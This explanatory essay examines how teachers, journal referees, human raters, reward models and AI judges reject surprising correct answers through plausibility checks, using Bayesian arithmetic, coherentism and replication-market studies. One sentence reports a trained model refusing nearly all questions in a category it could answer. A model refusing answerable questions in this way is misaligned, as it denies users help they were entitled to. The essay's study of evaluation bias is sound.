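# How evaluators judge claims by their own beliefs, and which correct answers they reject

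## What it means to check a claim against one's beliefs

In a plausibility check, an evaluator judges a claim only by how well it fits the evaluator's existing beliefs. The evaluator is whoever or whatever accepts, rejects or scores the claim, such as a teacher marking homework, a referee for a scientific journal, a paid rater comparing two chatbot answers, or a language model grading another model's work. Evaluators rely on this check constantly because other ways of testing a claim take more work. It usually works, but it fails when a correct answer seems wrong to the evaluator.

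Suppose a grader with no map or answer key is marking answers to the question of whether Reno lies east or west of San Diego. The correct answer is "west", because the Pacific coast slants so far east as it runs south that San Diego is at about 117 degrees west and Reno at nearly 120. But the grader knows that San Diego is on the coast of California and that Reno is in Nevada, the next state inland. The grader concludes that Reno must be to the east and marks "west" wrong.

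Most people get this question wrong. In *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, Stevens and Coupe (1978) ran three experiments on such questions and found large, systematic errors whenever the two places were in different states or countries. People distorted the relation between the places to match the relation between the larger units. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people remember a city's position only relative to other places in its own state, and have to infer its position relative to places elsewhere from the positions of the states. The grader's reasoning was therefore not foolish, because the grader had only a generally good belief to apply, and it fails in this case.

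### Four ways to check a claim

*A Model of Plausibility* (Connell and Keane, 2006) describes how people judge whether a description fits what they know. They first build a mental picture of what the words describe, filling in causes from their own knowledge, and then assess how well that picture matches past experience. Corroboration from separate pieces of knowledge raises plausibility, while a convoluted explanation or the need to conjecture something unmentioned lowers it. For example, a balloon that lands on a pin and bursts is more plausible than one that lands on a pin and melts, because the melting requires the reader to suppose that the pin was extremely hot. The reader makes this judgment without checking what happened to the balloon. Connell and Keane modelled everyday events described in pairs of sentences, not examination answers, but the mechanism carries over easily enough.

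Language models run the same check when a developer asks them to. *Autolearn* (2026) includes the full instructions for a model that vets question-and-answer pairs. If a question concerns a causal mechanism, the model must ask whether the mechanism works that way "based on established science", whether known physical, chemical or biological constraints would prevent it, and whether the speed or size is realistic. It must fail any mechanism that contradicts established science, even if the general topic is respectable, so it would also fail a correct account of something that established science has wrong.

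An evaluator can instead test the claim directly. The geography grader can open an atlas, and a programmer can run the code. Some requests to a language model also allow direct tests. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a prompt for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of software can check whether the poem follows this rule, without relying on the evaluator's beliefs.

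An evaluator can also check the reasoning step by step, judging only whether each step is sound given the previous ones. The checker in *Autolearn* does this for one class of questions, those about what follows from an assumed premise. It judges the logic and ignores whether the premise is true. The online RLHF Book (the full text of Lambert's textbook) describes process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a written solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. A surprising conclusion can pass this kind of check if the evaluator follows every step.

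An evaluator can also compare the claim with the author's other statements. This is easy with a language model, which can be asked the same question many times. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, sampled 32 answers to each question and used the agreement among them to judge how far to trust the most common answer. This check doesn't depend on the evaluator's own view of the subject, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

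Real evaluators mix these methods. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, nearly all of them editors of mathematics journals. In principle, a mathematical paper contains everything a referee needs to verify it line by line, but the editors said that referees do something closer to a "plausibility check". They skip steps that look plausible and slow down at anything suspicious, such as a result that seems too strong for the methods behind it. Referees use plausibility to decide where to look, then judge what they find there by the proof. This is much safer than relying on plausibility alone, as the geography grader had to. Referees still miss errors in passages that seem plausible, and sometimes a closer look doesn't settle whether a result is correct. One editor could not get anybody to give an opinion on a paper, and eventually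 learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake.

### Why evaluators fall back on plausibility

Checking a paper properly takes a long time. Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that refereeing one takes eight to ten hours on average. Some had spent 50 hours, and one remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. In the experimental sciences, more time would not be enough, because the referee cannot repeat the experiments and has to trust the data.

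People who grade AI output work quickly. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to assess the quality of legal work, practising lawyers and professional annotators made about 3,070 judgements of AI-written documents in 242 hours. That is roughly five minutes each, which leaves little time to look things up. Even so, the study valued their time at $48,500.

Many evaluators also lack the expertise to check the claims they judge. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024), Google told the contractors who rate its Gemini model to stop skipping questions outside their field, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. That may be true, but a rater who half understands an answer about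 cardiology can do little more with its content than judge whether it sounds right. Expertise does not remove the difficulty either. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with doctorates who had limited time to check claims in their own fields reached only 60.8% accuracy.

Sometimes there is no answer key. Yue and Vance give this as the reason developers let language models assign rewards in training.

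### Raters, reward models and AI judges

Plausibility checks matter for language models because raters' grades shape what the models learn. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They show raters two or more answers to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind.

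Raters cannot read every answer that the last stage generates, so a second model stands in for them. This is the reward model. It learns from the raters' choices to give each answer a score, r, such that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

That formula does not include whether an answer is true. If raters reject "west" because it sounds wrong, the reward model learns to score it low, just as it would if they had checked an atlas. Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. Some early projects had raters record the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but even these reduced it to a win or loss before training the reward model, so the rater's reasons are lost. Developers have not always told raters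 what to look for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic researchers wrote that they mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers. Developers use judges to test finished models and to provide the reward during training, and *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) covers both uses. AI judges cost a fraction of what human graders do. As a rule of thumb, the Manning edition of Lambert's textbook describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data as low in noise and high in bias. Averaging over many grades tends to reduce noise but not bias, so a judge's mistaken belief can affect every grade that depends on it.

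How much a judge relies on its own beliefs depends largely on what it gets to read. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge receives the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, which the developers supply as the correct one. The model earns a reward of 1 if the judge finds that the two answers match and 0 otherwise. This comes close to a direct test. Most of the judges in Yue and Vance's experiments received only the question and the answer, and returned a probability that the answer was correct. These judges could rely only on what they had learned in training, like the geography grader.

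### Four outcomes, and what accuracy hides

An evaluator judges correctly by accepting a correct claim or rejecting a wrong one. A false rejection means marking a correct claim wrong or scoring it down, and a false acceptance means marking a wrong claim correct or scoring it up.

A single accuracy figure that combines all four outcomes hides how often each one occurs. An evaluator's prior is the probability the evaluator gives a claim before seeing the evidence offered for it, and a surprising claim is one with a low prior. In an invented batch of 1,000 claims, 300 surprise the evaluator, and 20 of those 300 are true.

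| Claim | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True, unsurprising (650) | 640 | 10 false rejections |
| True, surprising (20) | 1 | 19 false rejections |
| False, unsurprising (50) | 40 false acceptances | 10 |
| False, surprising (280) | 10 false acceptances | 270 |

This evaluator judges 921 of 1,000 claims correctly, which most people would call good grading, but it rejects 19 of the 20 surprising true claims. Accepting all 20 would raise accuracy by less than two percentage points. Even scoring the true claims separately barely reveals the problem, since the evaluator accepts 641 of those 670, or almost 96%. The failure is visible only when someone sorts the claims by how surprising they were. It can also happen outside an invented example. In Yue and Vance's experiments, accuracy looked normal while a trained model refused nearly all the questions in a category that it could answer.

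The table alone doesn't establish bias, though. Only one in fifteen of the surprising claims was true, so an evaluator with no other information does well to reject them all.

### Surprising, contrary, new and unfamiliar

People often say "surprising" when they mean that a claim contradicts a theory, is new, or is oddly worded. Reno's location surprises people and also contradicts their theory that cities are positioned relative to each other as their states are. But a claim can be surprising without contradicting a theory. The chance that a particular stranger was born on 29 February is about one in 1,461, yet such a birthday contradicts no theory, and most of us would believe the stranger. A claim can also contradict a theory without being very surprising. A physicist who already expects a theory to break down somewhere may not be much surprised by a result that contradicts it.

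Novelty is different from surprise. Atlases have shown for generations that Reno is west of Los Angeles, yet this still surprises people, while a new measurement that agrees with all the earlier ones surprises nobody. So an experiment in which referees mark down new ideas does not by itself show that they mark down surprising ones. They might find new ideas harder to assess.

Connell and Keane (2004) asked people to rate the plausibility of pairs of sentences, and varied both the kind of inference that linked the events and the statistical associations between the words. Causally linked events got the highest ratings, and the word associations had no reliable effect. So when people read simple sentences, they seem to judge plausibility by what the words describe, not by how familiar the combination of words is. This is less safe to assume of language models, because they learn from the statistics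 of text.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) shows how a study can separate these properties, and how hard it is to do so completely. Its AI judges rated documents for empirical plausibility, expert vocabulary and conventions, and internal coherence, with a separate request for each so that one rating could not influence another. But the plausibility scale still combined contradicting accepted theory with being improbable. A document scored one point out of three if its claim would need "a major paradigm shift", and the instructions treated any such claim as unlikely to be true for that reason.

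The geography grader had some reason to doubt "west". Doubting a claim in proportion to how unlikely it seems is good judgement, even though some true claims will lose marks as a result. The dispute is over whether raters, referees and AI judges mark down surprising correct answers more than the odds justify, and if so, by how much. Suppose the answer had included the longitudes of both cities, from a source the grader normally trusts, and the grader had still marked it wrong, or had decided that the longitudes must be misprints because of the conclusion they supported. The odds might then no longer justify the lost marks.

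## How much a surprising claim should be discounted

Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount that the odds justify. The rule is easiest to use with odds in place of probabilities, so that a 1% chance becomes odds of 1 to 99:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A surprising claim starts with low odds, so it needs a high ratio to become probable. The evaluator's prior belief about the claim should affect only the starting odds, not the likelihood ratio.

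### What one report should change

Suppose a laboratory reports that an old allergy drug slows a certain cancer. The evaluator thinks very few such drugs do, and gives the claim a prior probability of 1%, but thinks the laboratory is 90% likely to be reliable. A reliable laboratory always gets the answer right, while an unreliable one says "yes" half the time, whether or not the drug works. This model comes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with one other model.

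If the drug works, the laboratory will say so with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If it doesn't, only an unreliable laboratory would say that it does, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which raises the odds that the drug works from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of about 16%.

It helps to count cases. Out of 10,000 drugs and laboratories like these, 100 drugs work, and 590 laboratories report a success:

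| Laboratories reporting a success | Reliable | Unreliable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| The drug does not work | 0 | 495 | 495 |
| Total | 90 | 500 | 590 |

The claim is true in 95 of the 590 cases, or 16%. Only 90 of the 590 laboratories are reliable, so the evaluator's trust in the laboratory should fall from 90% to about 15%. It should fall this far even for a laboratory with a good reputation, because the drug probably doesn't work, and if it doesn't, only an unreliable laboratory could have said that it does.

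Both changes are correct, and they go together. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) gives a smaller-scale example. When somebody tells you that the Earth is flat, you should find it very slightly more likely than before, and find the speaker less reliable. So trusting a source less because it said something improbable is not in itself a bias, as the psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued in 1993 alongside experiments on scientists. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) also treats distrust of stated information as compatible with Bayesian updating.

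The result does depend on the coin, which gives an unreliable laboratory a 50% chance of answering "yes" because only two answers are possible. The stranger's claim to have been born on 29 February has a prior far below 1%, but someone who made up a birthday at random would be just as unlikely to pick that date. The likelihood ratio is then about 13,000, and the evaluator should end up 90% sure of the birthday, with trust in the stranger unchanged. Evaluators should worry about a claim that is improbable if the source is honest but quite likely if the source is careless.

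### Counting the same doubt twice

Now suppose the evaluator lowers their trust in the laboratory to 15% because it has reported something very unlikely, then uses that lower figure to decide how much to believe the report. With 0.15 in place of 0.9, the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 1.4, which makes the report almost no evidence at all, and belief in the claim ends at about 1.4% instead of 16%.

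This counts the prior twice. Trust fell to 15% only because the claim had a prior of 1%, and the odds already include that prior. Using the lower figure to weigh the same report applies it again. By the same reasoning, the evaluator could make another pass, which would reduce trust to below half a percent and the likelihood ratio to 1.007.

The table shows that the 15% is an average over two very different situations. If the drug works, 90 of the 95 laboratories (95%) are reliable, and if it doesn't, none are. An evaluator who uses 15% in both halves of the calculation wrongly assumes that the laboratory's reliability is unrelated to whether its report was true.

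The evaluator may still apply the lower trust in the laboratory to its other reports. If the laboratory next reports an unrelated claim with a prior of 50%, the evaluator should now believe it with a probability of 58%, not 95%. A second report about the same drug takes more care, because the probabilities that the drug works and that the laboratory is reliable depend on each other. If an unreliable laboratory's reports are independent coin tosses, two reports in a row that the drug works should raise belief in the drug to 27%. An evaluator who remembers only a 16% chance that the drug works and a 15% chance that the laboratory is reliable, and forgets the dependence, gets 21%.

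Forgetting of this kind may be hard to avoid. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, point out that tracking every dependency among 300 yes-or-no beliefs would take about 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In their model, people store each belief separately and lose the connections. Small errors then build up from one report to the next, and the simulated person judges contrary evidence more harshly and becomes slower to give up an early opinion. They also quote the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who thought it sensible to interpret new evidence in the light of old knowledge but objected to people's "readiness to use evidence already processed in a biased manner" to support the belief behind the bias.

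Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, call a closely related mistake "double updating". In their example, two people see the same series of signals about whether A or B is true. Three clear signals favour A, two favour B, and five are ambiguous. Each clear signal is right two times in three. One person begins 75% sure of A and the other 25% sure. If both ignored the ambiguous signals, as they should, they would finish 86% and 40% sure of A. Instead, each reads every ambiguous signal as favouring whatever they currently believe and remembers it as if it had been clear, so they finish over 99% and 2% sure.

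Fryer and colleagues then asked more than 600 people online to read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty. People at opposite extremes of prior belief differed by 0.8 standard deviations in how they read the summaries. More than half of the participants moved further from the average opinion on at least one topic. These results fit double updating but don't prove it, since some richer set of background beliefs could make almost any response Bayesian, as Fryer and colleagues concede.

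*Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence* (Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton, 2018) reports a cleaner test. Participants learned that one country had succeeded in one of six missile tests and another in four of six. Then a missile of unknown origin went off on the border. The two countries were equally likely to have attempted a launch, so the right response is to raise one's opinion of both by the same amount. Among participants who weren't asked who launched it, 14% did this. Another 12.5% raised both but favoured the stronger country, as double updating predicts, and 35% raised only the stronger country, as though they had seen it launch the missile. A separate group estimated the chance that the missile came from the stronger country at 78% on average, close to the correct answer of 80%. So people can interpret evidence well and still go wrong when they reuse their interpretation.

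### Rejecting true claims without bias

Most evaluators have to give a verdict, and a natural rule is to accept a claim only if it is more likely true than not. An evaluator who reasons perfectly gives the claim about the cancer drug a 16% chance of being true, and so rejects it. By the same rule, the evaluator rejects all 590 reports in the table, including the 95 that are true. This evaluator is right 84% of the time, while one who accepted every report would be right 16% of the time.

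So systematic false rejection needs no bias. The verdict doesn't even reveal whether the evaluator is double counting, because 16% and 1.4% both lead to rejection. The difference appears in scores, or in claims that are surprising but not quite so surprising. With the same laboratory and other priors, the figures are:

| Prior | Correct trust after the report | Correct belief | Belief with double counting |
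|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 16% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 64% | 68% | 34% |
| 20% | 78% | 83% | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 94% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

An evaluator who reasons correctly accepts claims with a prior above 5%, while one who double counts accepts them only above about 14%. The second evaluator therefore wrongly rejects claims with priors between 5% and 14%. A study that tested only wildly improbable claims would miss this error, because both evaluators reject those claims. The bottom row shows the opposite error, where double counting gives slightly too much credit to a source that says what the evaluator already expects. That error is small here.

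To be accepted, a claim needs evidence with a likelihood ratio greater than the odds against it. The ratio must exceed 99 at a prior of 1%, and 999 at a prior of 0.1%. A single laboratory of this kind would have to be over 98% reliable for its report alone to justify accepting the cancer claim. Two ordinary laboratories are enough if they are independent, because their ratios multiply to 361, which raises belief to 78%. Trust in the first laboratory also recovers from 15% to 74%. An evaluator who double counts each new report reaches only 2% belief after two laboratories and would need six to pass 50%. Double counting therefore delays acceptance, and may prevent it if nobody runs the additional studies.

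All of this assumes that the 1% prior is correct. Suppose that 10% of such drugs actually work. Then 950 of every 1,400 reported successes are true, but an evaluator with a 1% prior rejects all 1,400, even though it reasons correctly from that prior. The evaluator also demands a likelihood ratio of 99 where 9 would be enough. Its trust in the laboratory falls to 15% when it should fall only to 64%, and it will carry that undeserved distrust over to whatever the laboratory reports next. If the prior is zero, no evidence can change the evaluator's mind.

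An evaluator's rejections alone don't show whether the evaluator is sound, has a bad prior, or double counts. Identifying a bad prior requires knowing how often claims of that kind turn out to be true. To detect double counting, one has to vary the strength of the evidence and see whether the evaluator's belief changes as much as it should.

### Hume, Kripke and evidence against what one knows

The threshold above is a precise version of the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave an early version in his 1748 essay on miracles. His test was whether it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. In the drug example, that means comparing the 495 false reports with the 95 true ones. There are more false reports, so the evaluator should not believe the claim.

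Hume also drew a much stronger conclusion, that no testimony could establish a miracle, or at least not one on which to found a religion. Earman, in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, argues that Bayesian analysis does not support the claim that testimony can never make a miracle credible. The arithmetic supports Earman, because several ordinary reports that agree can together amount to "extraordinary" evidence. If an event has a prior probability of one in a million and each witness is as reliable as the laboratory, four independent witnesses raise belief in it to about 12%, and a fifth raises it to 71%.

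Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, defends Hume against what he calls an "abusive and merciless attack", so the dispute over how to read the essay continues. The best case for Hume's doubts is probably that the witnesses may not be independent. Five people from the same congregation who have talked the matter over are not the five independent witnesses that the multiplication requires. But this is an objection to particular testimony, so it has to be made case by case.

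A more radical argument would let an evaluator ignore all contrary evidence. Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published it the following year. The argument is that if I know something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading. I should disregard misleading evidence. So once I know something, I may disregard all future evidence against it. Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, but it is surprisingly hard to say which step is wrong. *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* contrasts the argument with Hume's remark that "the wise man proportions his belief to the evidence."

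Harman answered that a person can lose knowledge by gaining new evidence. I may know today that any evidence against my belief would be misleading, but when I meet some, I may no longer know that the belief is true, so I have no grounds for calling the evidence misleading. The drug example fits this answer. An evaluator who is 99% sure that the drug doesn't work would ordinarily claim to know it, but should be only 84% sure after one report and 22% sure after two independent reports. A dogmatist who dismissed each report as it arrived would still be 99% sure.

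The dogmatist's mistake is also a form of double counting. Being 99% sure is a good reason to expect that a contrary report is wrong, but Bayes' rule already fully accounts for this in the prior odds. Discarding the report as well counts the same confidence twice. The dogmatist's argument does work for someone who is exactly 100% sure, but few people should be that sure of anything a grader is likely to meet.

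Kripke's own version is harder to answer, because it concerns what to do before any evidence appears. Someone who knows that a belief is true could resolve now to avoid any evidence against it. Harman's reply doesn't cover this case, because there is no evidence yet to take the knowledge away. Probability theory offers a partial answer. As long as there is some chance of being wrong, a person who will reason correctly can expect to do at least as well by looking at evidence as by avoiding it, provided that looking takes no money or effort. But philosophers still disagree about whether someone who really knows something has any chance of being wrong about it.

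### Whether fitting together is a sign of truth

The plausibility check resembles a theory of knowledge called coherentism. Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes coherentism as the view that a belief is justified by its coherence with other beliefs. On this view, no belief is basic, and beliefs support each other.

The standard objection to relying on coherence, called the isolation objection, is that coherence is a relation among beliefs and so need not tell us anything about the world outside them. A well-made novel is coherent even though its story is invented. For any coherent set of beliefs, there could be another that is just as coherent and contradicts it, and coherence alone gives no reason to prefer either. Most coherentists respond by giving special standing to beliefs that are close to experience.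 The philosopher Paul Thagard, for instance, generally judges beliefs by how well they explain one another, but gives reports of observations a degree of acceptability of their own.

C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour disagreed about how much credibility such beliefs need. Lewis argued in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it very probable, because liars would be unlikely to hit on the same story. But he thought that each witness had to have at least a little credibility. BonJour replied in 1985 that independence was enough. Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right on the usual definition of independence. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a witness whose word is worthless has a likelihood ratio of 1, and any number of ones multiplied together still make 1, so agreement among such witnesses doesn't make their story more probable.

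Even when sources are credible and independent, a more coherent set of claims isn't always more likely to be true. Suppose two laboratories like the one above agree on a claim. One measure of coherence is how striking their agreement is, which for two identical statements equals one divided by the prior. This gives 100 for a claim with a prior of 1% and only 2 for a claim with a prior of 50%, but the first claim ends up 78% probable and the second 99.7%. Olsson showed in 2005 that any measure of coherence that distinguishes such cases has the same kind of problem. The priors differ in this example, but Bovens and Hartmann had already obtained a similar result with the priors held fixed. They found pairs of sets of three statements in which one set is more probable when the sources are fairly unreliable and the other when they are fairly reliable, so no measure based only on the statements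 can rank the sets correctly in both cases.

These results concern only what must always hold, so coherence might still be a good guide most of the time. The philosopher Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for nearly all the measures of coherence that philosophers take seriously, the more coherent set of claims was usually also the more probable one. This seems to support the plausibility check as useful on average, though it is weakest where the evaluator's own beliefs have the least independent support.

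Adding an explanation can also quickly change whether claims cohere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reports, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety can't fly, which clash until a third person mentions that Tweety is a penguin. In the geography example, the slant of the coast reconciles "west" with what the grader believes. A grader who doesn't know about the slant can't tell from the misfit alone whether the answer is wrong or they are missing a fact.

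### Sources that learn what evaluators expect

If evaluators trust a source more when it agrees with them, the source has a reason to agree with them. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) presents an economic model of this for newspapers. In the model, readers who are unsure of a newspaper's quality reasonably infer that it is higher when its reports match what they already believed. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

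The laboratory faces the same choice. Suppose it is reliable and discovers that the cancer drug works. If it says so, the evaluator's trust in it falls to 15%. If it says that the drug is useless, trust rises to 95%. The laboratory therefore has an incentive to misreport its result, even though the evaluator has reasoned perfectly in both cases. The incentive would be stronger with an evaluator who counted the surprise twice. Independent evidence may be a remedy, since slanting in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model becomes less severe when readers can learn from another source what actually happened.

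Von Sydow and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning whom to trust. Trust can depend on outcomes, as when a doctor compares pregnancy tests with later births, or on how well a source's reports match one's current beliefs. People often have only the second to go on, but it can go badly wrong when belief and trust keep reinforcing each other. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated groups of 50 people who exchanged views about a true claim over 50 rounds, using a model of Olsson's in which a source can be worse than chance. People who adjusted their trust to fit their beliefs did better early on, but more of their groups ended up stuck away from the truth. When opposing camps formed, each could come to treat the other as so unreliable that its reports counted in favour of the opposite conclusion. A correct report could then push belief further from the truth, whereas under the Bovens and Hartmann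 model distrust can at worst make a report worthless.

### Why a panel with one prior is one check

People often check a doubtful judgement by asking more evaluators, but the likelihood ratios of their judgements can be multiplied only if the judgements are independent. So although two laboratories were enough to establish the cancer claim, two evaluators are not necessarily much better than one at judging it. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* gives the usual definition of independence for reports: once we know whether a claim is true, learning what one source said about it doesn't change what we should expect another to say.

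Evaluators who share a prior don't meet this condition. Suppose five referees all give the cancer claim a prior of 1%, read the same report and reason correctly. They all arrive at a probability of 16% and reject the claim. The last four verdicts add no information, because they could have been predicted from the first. If the prior should have been 10%, all five referees have made the same error.

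Evaluators share some of their mistakes but not others. Suppose that on 10% of questions with a surprising correct answer, every grader holds the same false belief and rejects the answer. On the remaining questions, each grader independently rejects the correct answer 10% of the time. Any one grader then rejects the correct answer 19% of the time. If all their errors were independent, three graders would all reject a correct answer in 0.7% of cases, but the actual figure is 10.1%. With ten graders, the independent figure would be almost zero, while the actual figure would still be about 10%. Adding graders corrects individual mistakes but not those caused by a shared belief. For the same reason, high agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that they are correct.

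People seem to grasp the principle when someone points it out. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, gave people a series of sources that all supported an unlikely claim. Trust in the sources fell after the first report and recovered as others agreed, just as it did for the laboratories. It fell again when people learned that the sources had all attended the same poor school. These people were told what the sources had in common, but graders who all picture Nevada as entirely east of California may not know that they have anything in common, and each will take the others' agreement as confirmation.

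## How often surprising results turn out to be right

To discount surprising claims by the right amount, an evaluator needs to know roughly how often they turn out to be true. Replications are a good source of evidence. In a replication, a new team repeats a published study as closely as it can, usually with more participants, and checks whether it gets the same result. The outcome doesn't depend on whether anyone found the original result believable, so it can be used to test both the finding and people's judgments of it.

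### Surprise and replication in psychology

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the repeats should also have found a positive result, but only 35 (36%) did.

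The Collaboration also had ratings of how surprising each original effect was. More surprising effects replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.244. If the 97 effects fell into two equal groups, one surprising and one not, a correlation of that size would mean that about 48% of the unsurprising effects and 24% of the surprising ones replicated.

This is direct evidence that more plausible results are more likely to be true, but it isn't strong. With 97 studies, the real correlation could reasonably be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.42. The Collaboration calculated 65 correlations between 13 study characteristics and five measures of success, and meant them to suggest hypotheses for later work. The link with surprise was about as strong when success meant that the replicating team said the effect had replicated (−0.241), but much weaker when it meant that the original effect lay within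 the new study's margin of error (−0.113).

Only 25% of the social psychology effects replicated, against 50% of those in cognitive psychology. If raters also found the social psychology effects more surprising, other differences between the two fields could explain part of the correlation between surprise and replication. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than surprise did. Psychologists usually measure that strength with a P value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. A result conventionally counts as positive when P is below 0.05. Of the original results with P below 0.001, 63% replicated, while only two of the 11 with P above 0.04 did.

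If journals had demanded extra evidence in proportion to how surprising a result was, the surprising results they published should have replicated about as often as the rest. They replicated less often, which suggests that these journals asked for too little extra evidence in 2008. But the project sampled only published results, so it did not measure how often the surprising results that referees rejected were true.

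### Betting on which findings will hold up

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) tested whether people could predict which findings would fail to replicate. They set up betting markets on 44 of the same studies before the results were known. Traders bought and sold contracts that paid $1 if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 30 cents meant that the traders collectively put the chance of replication at roughly 30%. The two rounds had 47 and 45 active traders, all psychology researchers with $100 each to trade.

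If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the traders were right about 29 of the 41 replications that finished in time, or 71%. Their average answers to a survey before trading were right only 58% of the time, and giving more weight to people who claimed more expertise lowered this to 50%. Since 25 of the 41 replications failed, someone who had read none of the papers could have scored 61% by predicting failure every time, which is better than the survey but worse than the market.

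Camerer and colleagues (2018) ran a similar exercise on 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 of the 21 replicated, and that the market and the survey each predicted 18 of the results correctly (86%). Part of the improvement may have come from the replications themselves. They had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original, so they were less likely to miss a real effect by chance and make a correct forecast look wrong.

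Gordon and colleagues pooled these two projects with two others, covering 103 findings in total. Their counts make it possible to separate the two kinds of error. The third row below shows a mechanical rule that accepts a finding if the original P value was 0.005 or less and otherwise rejects it. That row is reconstructed from the replication rates they give for strong and weak evidence.

| Method | Correct (of 103) | False rejections (of 50 that replicated) | False acceptances (of 53 that failed) |
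|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 75 | 3 | 25 |
| Survey | 68 | 2 | 33 |
| P value rule | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| Accept everything | 50 | 0 | 53 |

Traders were right about 28 of the 31 findings they doubted, but only 47 of the 72 they believed. This is good evidence for treating implausibility as at least a reason for suspicion, because published findings that informed people doubt usually don't replicate. Most of the traders' mistakes were believing findings that didn't replicate. On average, they put the chance of replication at 63%, but only 49% of the findings replicated.

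The P value rule did as well overall as the market without using any information about what the studies claimed, though it rejected far more findings of both kinds. But the traders could also read the original papers, including the P values, so their score reflects how they judged both the plausibility of the claims and the evidence for them.

An experiment with laypeople comes closer to separating the two. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave 233 people without professional training in the field short, plain descriptions of 27 studies. They predicted replication with 59% accuracy from the descriptions alone, and with 67% accuracy when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Laypeople's sense of what is plausible therefore improved accuracy by perhaps nine points over a coin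 toss, and information about the evidence added about eight more.

Software predicts replication with similar accuracy. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on data from four replication projects and correctly predicted 71% of outcomes in a new set of studies. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* (2025) cites a deep learning system that reached 68% using the original article. Some structured group forecasts do somewhat better. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports accuracy between 61% and 86% for large forecasting projects.

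### Accuracy on the findings that people doubted

The traders' overall accuracy of about 70% is a poor measure of how well they recognize surprising truths. The pooled data include 31 surprising findings, meaning ones the traders thought more likely to fail than to replicate. Three of them replicated. That is about 10%, though with so few cases the underlying rate could be anything from 3% to 25%. The traders were therefore right about 90% of the surprising findings. They were wrong about all three that replicated, but that follows from how "surprising" is defined here.

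A later project found a higher rate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate, then reran the 12 with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. Ten of the top 12 replicated, as did four of the bottom 12. The wide gap shows that the traders could partly tell which findings would replicate, but rejecting the 12 they doubted most would have meant rejecting four that held up.

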